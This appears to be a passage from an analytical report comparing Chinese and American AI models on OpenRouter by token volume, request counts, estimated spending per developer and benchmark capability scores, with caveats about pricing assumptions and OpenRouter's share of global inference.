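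Chinese models led by about four to one in tokens that week but were almost level in requests. By December the four American developers were slightly ahead. The top-nine cutoff exaggerates the token lead, but much of the difference comes from the length of the requests. In the first week of December, requests to DeepSeek averaged at least 39,000 tokens, compared with at most 24,000 for requests to all other developers. These estimates combine the token totals with the request counts that 刘 reports.

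The number of requests doesn't measure users or finished jobs either, because an agent makes a request at every step. But each step counts only once, no matter how much history the agent resends.

#### A worked comparison of spending

CodeSOTA estimated spending by multiplying each developer's tokens by an average price. In the four weeks to mid-April, Anthropic's models processed 9.44 trillion tokens. At $7.78 per million tokens, that comes to $73.4 million. The table shows the same calculation for the nine largest developers.

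| Developer | Tokens (trillions) | Average price per million | Estimated spending (millions) | Rank by tokens | Rank by spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10.15 | $1.16 | $11.8 | 1 | 4 |
| Xiaomi | 9.90 | $1.45 | $14.4 | 2 | 3 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 9.71 | $0.77 | $7.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 9.44 | $7.78 | $73.4 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 7.47 | $5.23 | $39.1 | 5 | 2 |
| MiniMax | 7.24 | $0.42 | $3.0 | 6 | 7 |
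| DeepSeek | 4.84 | $0.31 | $1.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Z.ai | 4.58 | $1.88 | $8.6 | 8 | 5 |
| StepFun | 3.66 | $0.16 | $0.6 | 9 | 9 |

Xiaomi and Alibaba each had more tokens than Anthropic, but users spent more than three times as much on Anthropic's models as on Xiaomi's and Alibaba's combined. The six Chinese developers together had 52% of the tokens and 22% of the spending.

The prices for American models are probably too high. Anthropic's average of $7.78 per million tokens is above the $5 it charged for input to its expensive Opus model, even though most of an agent's tokens are input and many are cached at a steep discount. The average depends heavily on the assumed mix of input and output. A spending tracker from the software company Vantage defaults to 80% input and 20% output when better data isn't available. For a model that costs $5 per million for input and $25 for output, that mix gives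 an average of $9. With 95% input, the average is $6, before any discount for caching.

But the American lead in spending is large enough to remain even if the estimate is far off. If the Chinese prices are right, American developers would still be ahead unless their true prices were below about 29% of the estimated ones. Some of the Chinese figures are probably too high too, because StepFun and Alibaba gave away many of their tokens.

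OpenRouter has since published its own data on spending by type of task, and American models lead there too. Writing code to implement a feature was the largest task in November, with 16.2% of all spending. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1%, according to 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 was sixth with 5.2%, although it processed 31% of all tokens on the platform that week.

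In October, Claude Opus 5.5 also received the most money for classification, such as labelling documents and sorting customer complaints. Only one Chinese model made the classification list, according to *DeepSeek调用量连续三周全球第一，但最赚钱的还是海外模型* (刘, 2026). However, Kimi K3.1 Pro's second place in coding shows that customers will spend substantial sums on a Chinese model for demanding work.

### OpenRouter's share of world use

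Clark estimated that OpenRouter handled roughly 1% of all inference (the running of trained models) when its traffic was about 28 trillion tokens a week, according to SaaStr. At that share, even if all of OpenRouter's customers had switched from Chinese to American models, the two countries' shares of world use would have changed by no more than one percentage point.

China's National Data Administration reported that China used 140 trillion tokens a day in March, according to The Manila Times, or about 980 trillion a week. That is 36 times OpenRouter's traffic in the first week of April, though the two organisations may not count tokens in the same way. The official figure would be about a third of Clark's world total. Most of that use presumably ran on Chinese models, so the official figure is better evidence of China's overall position than OpenRouter's traffic is.

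OpenRouter's share has probably grown since Clark made his estimate, because its traffic rose to 235 trillion tokens a week by early December. It would now have about 8% of the world total if use elsewhere had not grown. That use almost certainly has grown, so the true share should be lower.

### Use and capability

Chinese models extended their lead in token use, but American models remained more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score at 161.3, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. The best Chinese models were Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max at 153.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 152.7. Kimi K2.5, one of the three Chinese models that led the leaderboard in March, scored 148.4, compared with 155.6 for Claude Opus 4.6.

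Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and scored 153.4. Qwen3.7-Max reached about the same level six months later, and GLM-5.2 seven months later. These delays are approximate, because the scores are uncertain by several points and the ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max overlap slightly.

Comparing countries is slightly different from comparing open and closed models. Qwen3.7-Max is Chinese but available only through an API, so GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model of the two.

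Both sides have advanced since then. Axios reported in July that Moonshot AI's new Kimi K3 rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. In November Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on Epoch's index to 174, according to the organisation's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

The Artificial Analysis index also shows a gap between open and closed models. Tunguz calculated that the best open-weight model averaged 47.5% of the top score over thirteen weeks from November 2025. By late May, DeepSeek V4 Pro had reached 80% of the top score, with 45.3 points against the leader's 56.3.

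The gap seems to have been wider in autumn, though this may not mean that open models had fallen further behind. At the end of September, 雷峰网 placed Step 5 Preview among the top two open models in the world with 44 points. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November, which would put the StepFun model at 68% of the leading score. But GLM-5.2 had scored 51 in June, which would have put it well ahead of Step 5 Preview in September, so Artificial Analysis probably changed its scale in between. Developers may also have released better open models after September.

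People who use OpenRouter mostly don't choose the most capable models from either country. In the week of 10 August, six models accounted for about 80% of the tokens among the top models that OpenRouter names. Tunguz estimates that these six offered about 77% of the best available quality at an average of 50 cents per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5. He still thinks the best model is worth its price for some work, such as designing the structure or security of a large program.
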